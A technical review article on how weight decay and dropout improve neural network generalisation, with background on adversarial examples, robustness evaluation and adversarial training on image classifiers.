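# Weight decay and dropout: from preventing overfitting to resisting adversarial inputs

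## Overfitting, regularisation and adversarial inputs

Weight decay and dropout are techniques for training neural networks. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and dropout sets some of the network's units to zero at random. Engineers adopted both to make networks more accurate on data outside the training set. Researchers later found that a tiny, deliberate change to an image can make an accurate network misclassify it, and some tested both techniques as defences against such changes.

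### Training and overfitting

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a probability for each class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the network as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a non-linear function to the result, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The individual outputs of a layer are called its units. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

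Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For an input x with correct label y, and with θ standing for all the weights together, the loss L(θ, x, y) supplies one. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. With p = 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, and with p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

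θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. In practice each step averages the gradient over a small random batch of training examples.

Engineers want a network to have a low average loss over all the inputs it will face in use. They can't compute that average, so they train the network to lower its average loss on a finite training set and use a separate test set to estimate its loss on other inputs. This estimate assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, an assumption that underlies most machine learning research, according to Goodfellow (2018) in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*.

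A flexible network can overfit, which means that it fits chance features of its training set as well as patterns that hold in general. Its test error is then usually well above its training error. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained several models on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each had an error rate of 0% on training images and 1.64% on test images. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, had error rates of 6.7% on training images and 7.4% on test images. The linear classifier has the smaller gap, but its test error is more than four times as high, so a smaller gap does not by itself make a model better.

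Regularisation is any change to training meant to improve performance on unseen data rather than on the training data, and it is easy to overdo. Szegedy and colleagues trained the same linear classifier at three strengths of weight decay. The weakest gave the errors of 6.7% and 7.4% just mentioned. Weight decay a hundred times stronger closed the gap, with errors of 10% in training and 9.4% on the test set. Another hundredfold increase raised the errors to 21.2% and 20%. This last model is too constrained to fit the digits well, though it does not overfit.

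### The attacker's problem

Szegedy and colleagues also gave adversarial examples their name. They started from images that a network classified correctly and searched for a small change that would make the network wrong. For every network they studied, and for each image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. An adversarial example in this sense is an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. If δ is the change, the attacker's problem is

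maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of the change, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker's aim is a wrong label, and a high loss is only a proxy for that.

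Three norms are common. Take a grey image of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, so an L∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change all four pixels by up to 0.1 each, for example to 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which in this example is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. Changing only the second pixel, from 0.4 to 0.6, gives the same L2 norm. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes, so an L0 budget of 1 lets the attacker change the first pixel from 0.2 to 1 but none of the others.

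A value of ε therefore can't be interpreted without its norm. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a photograph by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the budget of 0.5 in the usual L2 test on the same photographs.

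Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the L∞ budget by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. Budgets have since grown well past 1/255, and Goodfellow later argued that the budget should be as large as possible while the original label stays correct, so that nobody has to relabel the changed image. The L2 norm is poorly suited to this on MNIST. In Goodfellow's example, a 4 and a 9 are only 2.83 apart, while a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is 4.8 from the original and still plainly a 4. Goodfellow calls the set-up a toy game for basic research, since real attackers need not keep their changes small.

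### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A better attack may find errors that a weaker one missed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the best attack within that budget.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

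x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) applied it with an L∞ budget of 0.3 to an MNIST network with 99.2% clean accuracy, reducing accuracy to 6.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient each time. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the attack projects the image back to the nearest point inside it. The search usually begins at a random point in this region, and the attacker can repeat it from several starting points.

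*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models and found that robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

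One of those models shows how such overestimates arise. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.30%. PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced this only to 79.67%, while the full set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. The model assigned probabilities so close to 1 that the gradient of its cross-entropy loss rounded to zero almost everywhere, so PGD had no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, which changes none of the model's decisions, PGD began to work. Researchers call this problem gradient masking. The network looks robust because the attack gets poor gradients, but adversarial examples still exist.

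For this reason the standard test is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and any defence in use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes this rule from cryptography, where a system has to stay secure even when its design is public. A defence may keep a fresh random draw secret, but the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. The paper also calls for adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence, because attacks tuned to older defences may fail on a new one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack, which is automated, is thus a minimum test. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard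 of robust models, one entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to that model.

Attackers can also do harm without access to a network's weights, since an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* and found that the altered images also misled commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

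### Adversarial training

The most successful defence so far puts the attack inside the training loop. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, which they made afresh against the current weights. Mądry and colleagues stated the general form as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attacker finds. For each batch, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with their altered versions, and takes a normal gradient step on the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this step lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network under PGD, so the case for the method is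 mainly that it works in experiments. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much compute. The method also suffers from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while it still rises on the training images.

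In RobustBench, a normally trained network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues reaches 87.14% and 44.04%. The best model, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% and 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. Making a network robust usually lowers its clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 41 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same architecture and found that clean accuracy was 7.92 percentage points lower on average.

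Probably no method can achieve a perfect score under this budget. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. In a small study, people shown the attacked images also scored about 90%, because some of the attacks had changed what the picture seemed to show.

### Average error and worst-case error

The normally trained network on RobustBench has 94.78% test accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy. Test accuracy is an average over randomly drawn inputs, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst point within the perturbation budget around each input. An attacker searches for such points by following the gradient, but they can be so rare that random sampling almost never finds them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even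 one failure.

Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with changes chosen by an optimiser, using their MNIST network with two layers of 100 units. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the training images. The optimised changes made the network misclassify every training image, although they averaged only 0.058 per pixel, measured in the same way.

There was nonetheless reason to expect regularisers to help. Goodfellow and colleagues recount that early explanations attributed adversarial examples to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little regularisation. If a network misclassifies points near its training data because it has fitted that data too closely, a remedy for overfitting should prevent some of those errors. But Szegedy and colleagues had already found that many of their adversarial examples also fooled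 networks trained on a separate half of the data, which would be odd if each example resulted from overfitting to one training set. Mądry and colleagues add that a boundary that keeps its distance from every input may have to be more complicated than one that only separates the classes. In their experiments, small networks that could learn the ordinary task failed to learn the robust one.

So a method that reduces overfitting need not protect against adversarial examples. The question is whether weight decay and dropout, when they make a network more accurate on average, also move the nearest misclassified points further away, and if so, by how much, under which perturbation budgets and against which attackers.

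## How weight decay improves generalisation

*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea behind weight decay to Tikhonov's 1943 work on problems with unstable solutions and to the later statistics literature on penalising large regression coefficients. Neural network researchers adopted it in the 1980s. There is an exact explanation of why weight decay reduces test error in linear networks, but it covers only part of what weight decay does in today's large networks.

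### First uses in the 1980s

Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton (1986), in *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, trained a small network to decide whether a tone in an artificial sound pattern rose at the beginning or stayed level. Each input was a noisy grid of 54 numbers, giving the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments. When they first trained the network on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, it learned to use chance features of the noise and did badly on new examples. They prevented this overfitting by generating a fresh example every time, and the network then classified 97.8% of cases correctly.

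Plaut and colleagues used weight decay in the same network, but to make its weights easier to interpret. At every update they subtracted 0.001% of each weight from itself, which removed weights that weren't useful. A weight stops changing when the decay balances the error gradient, so its final size indicates how much the error depends on it.

Hinton reported in 1987 that weight decay also improves generalisation. In his review *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1989), he explained that a penalty on large weights favours simple models, in which few variables interact strongly, and tends to prevent a network from memorising its training cases like a lookup table. He also cited a result for linear networks. Adding independent random noise of variance s² to each input raises the expected squared error by s²‖w‖², so penalising ‖w‖² is the same as training for resistance to that noise. The result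 does not cover input changes that an attacker chooses.

### The penalised loss

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, set out to explain the improvement mathematically. They add a penalty to the ordinary training error E₀:

E(w) = E₀(w) + (λ/2) Σ wᵢ²

The derivative of the penalty with respect to wᵢ is λwᵢ, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η becomes

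w ← w − η(∇E₀(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇E₀(w)

Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ and then applies the usual gradient update. With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.01, the factor is 0.999. A weight that has no influence on the training error falls to about 37% of its starting value after 1,000 steps and keeps falling. A weight that does affect the error settles where the gradient update offsets the decay in each step.

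### Directions that the training data never use

To find out how weight decay affects test error, Krogh and Hertz analyse a single linear unit with N inputs, whose output is (1/√N) Σ wᵢxᵢ. The correct answers come from a "teacher", a unit of the same form with unknown weights u. Training minimises half the sum of squared errors over p examples, plus the weight decay penalty. If the input components are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the expected squared error on a new input is ‖u − w‖²/N, so the unit generalises well when its weights are close to the teacher's.

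The training inputs enter the gradient only through the matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is (1/N) Σ xᵢxⱼ, summed over the training set. Krogh and Hertz call A the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in input space, and the eigenvalue Aᵣ measures how strongly the training inputs vary along direction r. Written in these directions, and with continuous time in place of separate steps, the learning rule splits into one independent equation per direction:

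dwᵣ/dt = Aᵣ(uᵣ − wᵣ) − λwᵣ

The term with Aᵣ pulls the weight towards the teacher's value, and the term with λ pulls it towards zero.

Suppose first that the targets contain no errors and that λ = 0. Where Aᵣ is positive, wᵣ converges to the correct value, uᵣ. Where Aᵣ = 0, no training input has any component in that direction, so wᵣ keeps its initial value. Such directions always exist when there are fewer training examples than weights, because A has at most p non-zero eigenvalues. A unit with 100 weights and 60 training examples has at least 40 of them.

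Suppose there are two inputs, and they are equal in every training example. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ then affects the training error, so the weights (3, −1) fit exactly as well as (1, 1). But on a new input of (1, 0.8), (3, −1) gives 2.2 and (1, 1) gives 1.8, before the constant factor 1/√N. The difference between the two solutions, (2, −2), lies entirely in the unused direction. It remains from the random starting point, and an attacker who can move an input in that direction can exploit it.

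With any λ above zero, the equation for an unused direction reduces to dwᵣ/dt = −λwᵣ, so the leftover component decays as e^(−λt). A very small λ therefore selects the smallest-norm weight vector that fits the training data, which is (1, 1) in the example. In a direction about which the data contain no information, decay replaces a random guess with zero. It can't recover the teacher's weight there, but Krogh and Hertz state that zero is the best choice on average.

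In this linear case, starting all weights at zero would give the same solution without decay, because each gradient step is a weighted sum of training inputs and adds nothing in the unused directions. Networks with hidden layers have to start from random weights because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, hidden units that start with identical weights and connections stay identical.

### Noise in the targets

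Weight decay has a second benefit when the training targets contain errors. Krogh and Hertz add independent random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to the teacher's answers. Training now pulls wᵣ towards a value that is partly noise, and the gap between teacher and learner settles at

uᵣ − wᵣ = (λuᵣ − zᵣ) / (λ + Aᵣ)

where zᵣ is the total noise that the training examples project onto direction r. It has mean zero and variance σ²Aᵣ. Squaring the gap and averaging over the noise removes the cross term and gives the expected error in direction r:

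(λ²uᵣ² + σ²Aᵣ) / (λ + Aᵣ)²

In the numerator, λ²uᵣ² is the cost of shrinking a weight that should have been larger, and σ²Aᵣ is the cost of fitting noise. The derivative of the whole expression with respect to λ is 2Aᵣ(λuᵣ² − σ²)/(λ + Aᵣ)³. It is negative for small λ, so a little decay always reduces the error if there is any noise, and it reaches zero at

λ = σ²/uᵣ²

The best weight decay strength λ in each direction is the noise variance σ² divided by the squared teacher weight, and it does not depend on Aᵣ. If the teacher's weights are random, the best λ is the same for every direction and equals σ² divided by the average squared teacher weight.

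The table evaluates the formula for uᵣ = 1 and σ² = 0.2, where the best λ is 0.2.

| Variation of the inputs, Aᵣ | Error with λ = 0 | Error with λ = 0.2 | Error with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Decay changes little where the inputs vary a lot, because the data already determine the weight well. Where they vary only slightly, a unit without decay needs a large weight to fit a small signal, and most of what it fits is noise. With Aᵣ = 0.1, its error is 2.0, twice what it would be with the weight set to zero. The optimal decay lowers the weight to a third of the teacher's value on average and cuts the error by two thirds.

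Too much weight decay harms generalisation. At λ = 2, ten times the best value, the error in the two directions with more variation is higher than it is without decay. Szegedy and colleagues' linear classifiers showed the same pattern on MNIST.

### NetTalk and the limits of the theory

Krogh and Hertz tested the idea on NetTalk, a task in which a network learns to pronounce English. The network takes a window of seven letters as input and outputs the phoneme for the middle one. Their network had 7 × 26 input units, 40 hidden units and 26 output units, with about 8,400 weights. They trained it on between 400 and 5,000 words, drawn at random from about 20,000, and tested it on 1,000 others. After 300 passes through the training set, the squared error on the test words was clearly lower with λ = 0.00008 than without decay. Values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave basically the same curves.

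They also recorded the lowest test error each network reached during training. This error was also lower with weight decay, so decay did more than prevent the late rise in error, which early stopping would also have avoided. The share of wrong phonemes fell by a smaller proportion than the squared error. A network's output can move closer to the correct one without changing which phoneme is nearest.

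NetTalk has a hidden layer and non-linear units, so the derivation does not strictly apply to it. Krogh and Hertz extend their argument by treating the network as approximately linear around a solution. If there are fewer training examples than weights, the solutions with zero training error form a curved surface in weight space, or possibly several disconnected ones. A small decay picks the point with the smallest norm on whichever surface training reaches. They say that nobody can prove this is the best point in general, but defend it as the choice Ockham would probably have made. The result about noisy targets carries over, with the same best λ, provided the errors are small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

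They also inferred that we should not expect a network with fewer examples than weights to generalise well. This turned out to be wrong. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) trained image classifiers with 11.6 and 25.6 million weights on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a network of this family had already achieved a test error of 2.86%.

### Weight decay as a prior and as a code length

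Bayesian statistics leads to the same penalty. Suppose that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and that the targets contain Gaussian noise of variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the most probable weights given the data are those that minimise

(1/2σ²) Σ (error)² + (1/2τ²) Σ wᵢ²

Multiplying this by σ² gives the penalised loss with λ = σ²/τ². This value of λ is the optimum Krogh and Hertz found, with the prior variance τ² in place of the average squared teacher weight. Using strong decay therefore amounts to assuming that the weights are small or the targets are noisy.

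Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, derive the formula from data compression. A sender wants to transmit the correct outputs to someone who has only the inputs, and can do so by sending a network's weights followed by its remaining errors. If both parties agree to encode weights and errors with Gaussian distributions, the number of bits needed for each value grows with its square, and the total message length is again the penalised loss. A network that memorises noise needs fewer bits for its errors but more for its weights. Hinton and van Camp regard this scheme as crude because it sends every weight with the same precision, even though the outputs may barely depend on some of them.

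Neither derivation can be used to set λ in practice, since the variances are unknown. Hinton and van Camp suggest trying several ratios and keeping the one that works best on a validation set (data held back from training). Nowlan and Hinton (1991) give the same advice.

### Decoupled decay in AdamW

Most large networks are now trained with Adam or a similar adaptive method instead of plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average s of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by about ηm/√s. Dividing by √s makes the steps similar in size for weights with small and large gradients.

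Weight decay and an L2 penalty are not equivalent under Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient λw is divided too. If two weights are equal in size but one has typical gradients of 1 and the other 0.01, Adam shrinks the second about a hundred times as fast, although λw is the same for both. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that for methods of this kind no penalty strength reproduces true weight decay, and they observe that common software libraries had implemented the L2 penalty under the name "weight decay".

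Their remedy, AdamW, leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks the weights in a separate term. In the form now common, the update is

w ← w − η( m/(√s + ε) + λw )

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now decays at the same relative rate. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, AdamW lowered test error by about 15% in relative terms compared with Adam plus an L2 penalty. AdamW was also easier to tune, because the best λ depended much less on the learning rate. The best λ was smaller for longer training runs.

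Weight decay also changes what training minimises. Under plain gradient descent, it adds a quadratic penalty to the loss. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that AdamW instead approximately minimises the original loss while keeping every weight at or below 1/λ in absolute value, which is 10 for the common setting λ = 0.1. The limit arises because the scaled gradient must cancel the decay term λw when the weights stop changing, and the scaled gradient's size there is at most about 1. They note that convergence remains unproven. They also propose "cautious" decay, which shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's step is moving it towards zero. This generally lowered the final validation loss in language models of 338 million to 2 billion parameters.

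### Layers with normalisation

Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, is a further complication because it makes a unit's normalised output independent of the scale of its weights. For each unit, it subtracts the batch mean from the weighted sum z = w·x and divides by the batch standard deviation. Doubling w doubles z, its mean and its standard deviation, so the result stays the same. Layer normalisation, which is usual in language models, rescales across the units of a layer instead. It has the same property when all the layer's weights are scaled by the same factor.

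In a normalised layer, smaller weights do not imply a simpler function. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, points out that scaling the weights down can make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the function the network computes. The weight norm of such a layer therefore does not indicate how sharply the output responds to the input. Weight decay still affects the function in an output layer that has no normalisation after it.

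Decay still matters because the length of the weight vector determines how far each training step turns it. Halving the length of the weights doubles the gradient, which makes the step twice as long in absolute terms and four times as long relative to the weights. For plain gradient descent, van Laarhoven therefore defines the effective learning rate as η/‖w‖², which rises as the weights shrink.

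The weights tend towards a length at which growth and decay balance. Since scaling w leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient g is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, a gradient step increases the squared length by η²‖g‖². Decay reduces it by about 2ηλ‖w‖². The two cancel when

η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ)

The left side is the length of a step relative to the length of the weights, or the angle in radians that each step turns them. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it is 0.01, a little over half a degree. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same expression. Van Laarhoven's paper prints the square root of η/λ, but its own formula for the weight norm leads to the square root of ηλ. Without decay, nothing offsets the growth of the weights, so each step turns them less and learning gradually stops.

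The effect of weight decay builds up over many steps. *From Learning Rates to Rotational Schedules* (2026) shows that a step with decay gives the new weights the same direction as a step without decay at learning rate η/(1 − ηλ), because the factor 1 − ηλ cancels when only direction is considered. For the values above, this learning rate is only 0.005% higher than η. Nearly all the influence of decay therefore comes from the length that the weights reach over time.

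Van Laarhoven tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers and batch normalisation. Combinations of η and λ that gave the same effective learning rate had roughly the same test error, and the best η was inversely proportional to λ, as the theory predicts. When he rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect on test error unless it was very large.

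### Image classifiers and training noise

Weight decay can improve generalisation even when the network still fits its training set perfectly. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on sets of 10,000 to 5 million images, using the same number of training steps for each set. On the smaller sets, where training passed over each image up to 500 times, the networks reached zero training error with or without decay, but those with decay had lower test error.

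A second experiment separates this benefit from the size of the weights. D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in every run. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss. Their test errors still differed, and only runs that started with a large learning rate achieved the best results. A theory in which weight decay works by selecting small weights can't explain this difference in test error.

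D'Angelo and colleagues base their own explanation on the cross-entropy loss. A network that classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering this loss by increasing its weights, which makes its logits larger. Weight decay stops this growth, so the loss and its gradients never vanish, and the random choice of training batches continues to disturb the weights. They conjecture that this noise steers training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Their measurements agree with the conjecture but do not prove it. The conjecture concerns sensitivity to changes in the weights, not to the changes an attacker makes to the input.

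### Language models and the effective learning rate

Large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so they have little chance to overfit it. D'Angelo and colleagues concluded that weight decay has no regularising effect in single-pass training, but helps by changing the effective learning rate and keeping training stable in bfloat16, a low-precision number format.

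Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this more strictly in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. For Adam-like methods, whose step length hardly depends on the size of the gradient, they define the effective learning rate of a weight matrix as η/‖W‖. They trained one model with λ = 0.1 and another with λ = 0, and the loss curves diverged under the same learning-rate schedule. When they adjusted the learning rate of the run without weight decay so that its effective learning rate matched the other run's at every step, the two loss curves differed by an average of only 0.0048. For comparison, changing the random initialisation or the order of the data in a 124-million-parameter model shifted the loss by 0.011 to 0.016.

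In 26 further comparisons, Liu and colleagues set different weight norms directly while keeping the effective learning rate the same. The median difference in loss was 0.0025. Exact scale invariance cannot fully explain why the losses were so close, because language models do not have it. Holding one set of normalisation parameters fixed made a model more nearly invariant but made the losses match less closely. The reason for the close match is still unknown.

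The effective learning rate probably also explains much of the apparent disagreement between experiments. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that billion-parameter models trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens, or word fragments, converged faster without decay. By contrast, *AlphaDecay* (2025) finds clear gains from decay in models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), λ = 0.5 was mostly best for short runs and 0.1 for the longest, and removing decay made most optimisers worse. Changing λ under a fixed learning-rate schedule changes the effective learning rate, which helps or hurts depending on whether the original schedule was too fast or too slow. Results also depend on when the loss is measured, because a run with decay often has higher loss at first and lower loss later.

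The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) replaces a joint search over learning rate and weight decay with two separate searches, one over the effective learning rate and one over the length at which the weights settle. Under ordinary AdamW, this length changes as the learning rate η falls, because it depends on the ratio of η to the decay coefficient λ. The report uses AdamC, a variant of AdamW that lowers λ along with η. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reports steadier weight and gradient norms with AdamC.

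### Repeated data, wrong labels and later training

Weight decay still helps prevent overfitting when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, models trained for 96 passes over only 1 billion distinct tokens benefited from decay. Even diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked words, benefited, although they already coped well with repetition.

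Ordinary weight decay can be improved on when some training labels are wrong. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) replaced up to 60% of training labels at random and compared ordinary decay with a variant. Ordinary decay multiplies all the singular values of a weight matrix by the same factor, while the variant subtracts the same amount from each and so suppresses weak directions more strongly. On 3,000 MNIST digits with 60% random labels, networks trained with the variant were up to 17.8 percentage points more accurate on clean test images and memorised fewer of the wrong labels.

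Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger decay during initial training helped models gain more from later fine-tuning on specific tasks. The models also overfitted the training data less, and a linear classifier could separate their internal representations more easily. These findings are compatible with the result of Liu and colleagues, which concerns the training loss, because two models can have the same loss and still differ in how well they adapt.

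### Training stability

Engineers often credit weight decay with stabilising training. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) examines this claim through the sharpness of the loss, which is its greatest curvature in any direction. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature S, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time. In neural networks, sharpness typically rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability.

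Saether and colleagues trained small networks on a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10. Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in all of them. In convolutional networks, it also damped the oscillations around 2/η. In fully connected networks, decay above a certain strength lowered the level that sharpness reached. With η = 0.02 and a decay strength of 0.02, a simple calculation predicts a sharpness of 99.98, but the observed value was about 80. The loss kept rising and falling from step to step at this lower sharpness, so the networks were still training at the edge of stability.

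## How dropout improves generalisation

Dropout reduces overfitting by adding random noise during training rather than by shrinking the weights. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) described and tested it more fully in *Dropout*. In linear regression, dropout is a form of weight decay that accounts for the size of each feature. In deep networks the two methods differ, and no one has yet fully explained why dropout works.

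### The algorithm

For every training case in a batch, the computer draws a random number rⱼ for each unit j, equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the unit's output yⱼ by rⱼ before passing it on, so unit i in the next layer receives

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ yⱼ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is a constant that training also adjusts. Units with rⱼ = 0 contribute nothing for that case, which leaves a smaller, "thinned" network. The computer calculates the prediction and the gradient on this thinned network only, so a weight attached to a dropped unit has a gradient of zero. It then averages the gradients over the batch and updates the single set of weights that all the thinned networks share.

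At test time every unit is present, so the next layer would receive more input than in training. Srivastava and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the weights by p, the probability of keeping a unit during training. They mostly used a p of 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for input units. On MNIST, test error hardly changed for p between 0.4 and 0.8 in the hidden layers. With much lower values, too few units took part in each training step, and the network did badly even on the training images.

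Dropout makes the gradients noisier, and training typically takes two to three times as long. Srivastava and colleagues recommend larger layers, with at least n/p units, where n is the best number without dropout and p is the probability of keeping a unit. They also recommend a learning rate 10 to 100 times as high as without dropout. To stop the weights from growing too large at such rates, they use a max-norm limit, which scales a unit's incoming weight vector back to a fixed length c whenever it grows longer.

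### The inverted form

Current software usually uses "inverted" dropout, which divides the output of every surviving unit by p during training and leaves the weights unchanged at test time. For example, a layer might have four units with outputs 2, 4, 1 and 3, which feed one unit in the next layer through weights of 1, 0.5, −2 and 1. Without dropout, that unit receives 2 + 2 − 2 + 3 = 5. In the dropout case, p = 0.5 and the mask drops the second unit.

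| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Input to the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, original form | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Training, inverted form | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Test, original form (weights halved) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Test, inverted form | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Over all 16 possible masks, the average training input equals the test-time input, which is 2.5 in the original form and 5 in the inverted form. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the two forms are equivalent after suitable rescaling. For the two to match, the inverted network's weights must start p times as large, and under plain gradient descent their learning rate must be p² times as large.

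Many libraries use p for the probability of dropping a unit, and recent papers usually report this drop rate. A drop rate of 0.1 means a keep probability of 0.9.

### Averaging thinned networks

Averaging the predictions of several different networks nearly always lowers test error, but training many large networks takes a lot of computation. Dropout can keep or remove each unit, so a network with n units has 2ⁿ thinned versions. Srivastava and colleagues describe dropout as a computationally efficient way to train a sample of these versions with shared weights. They describe the scaled network used at test time as an approximation to averaging the thinned networks' predictions.

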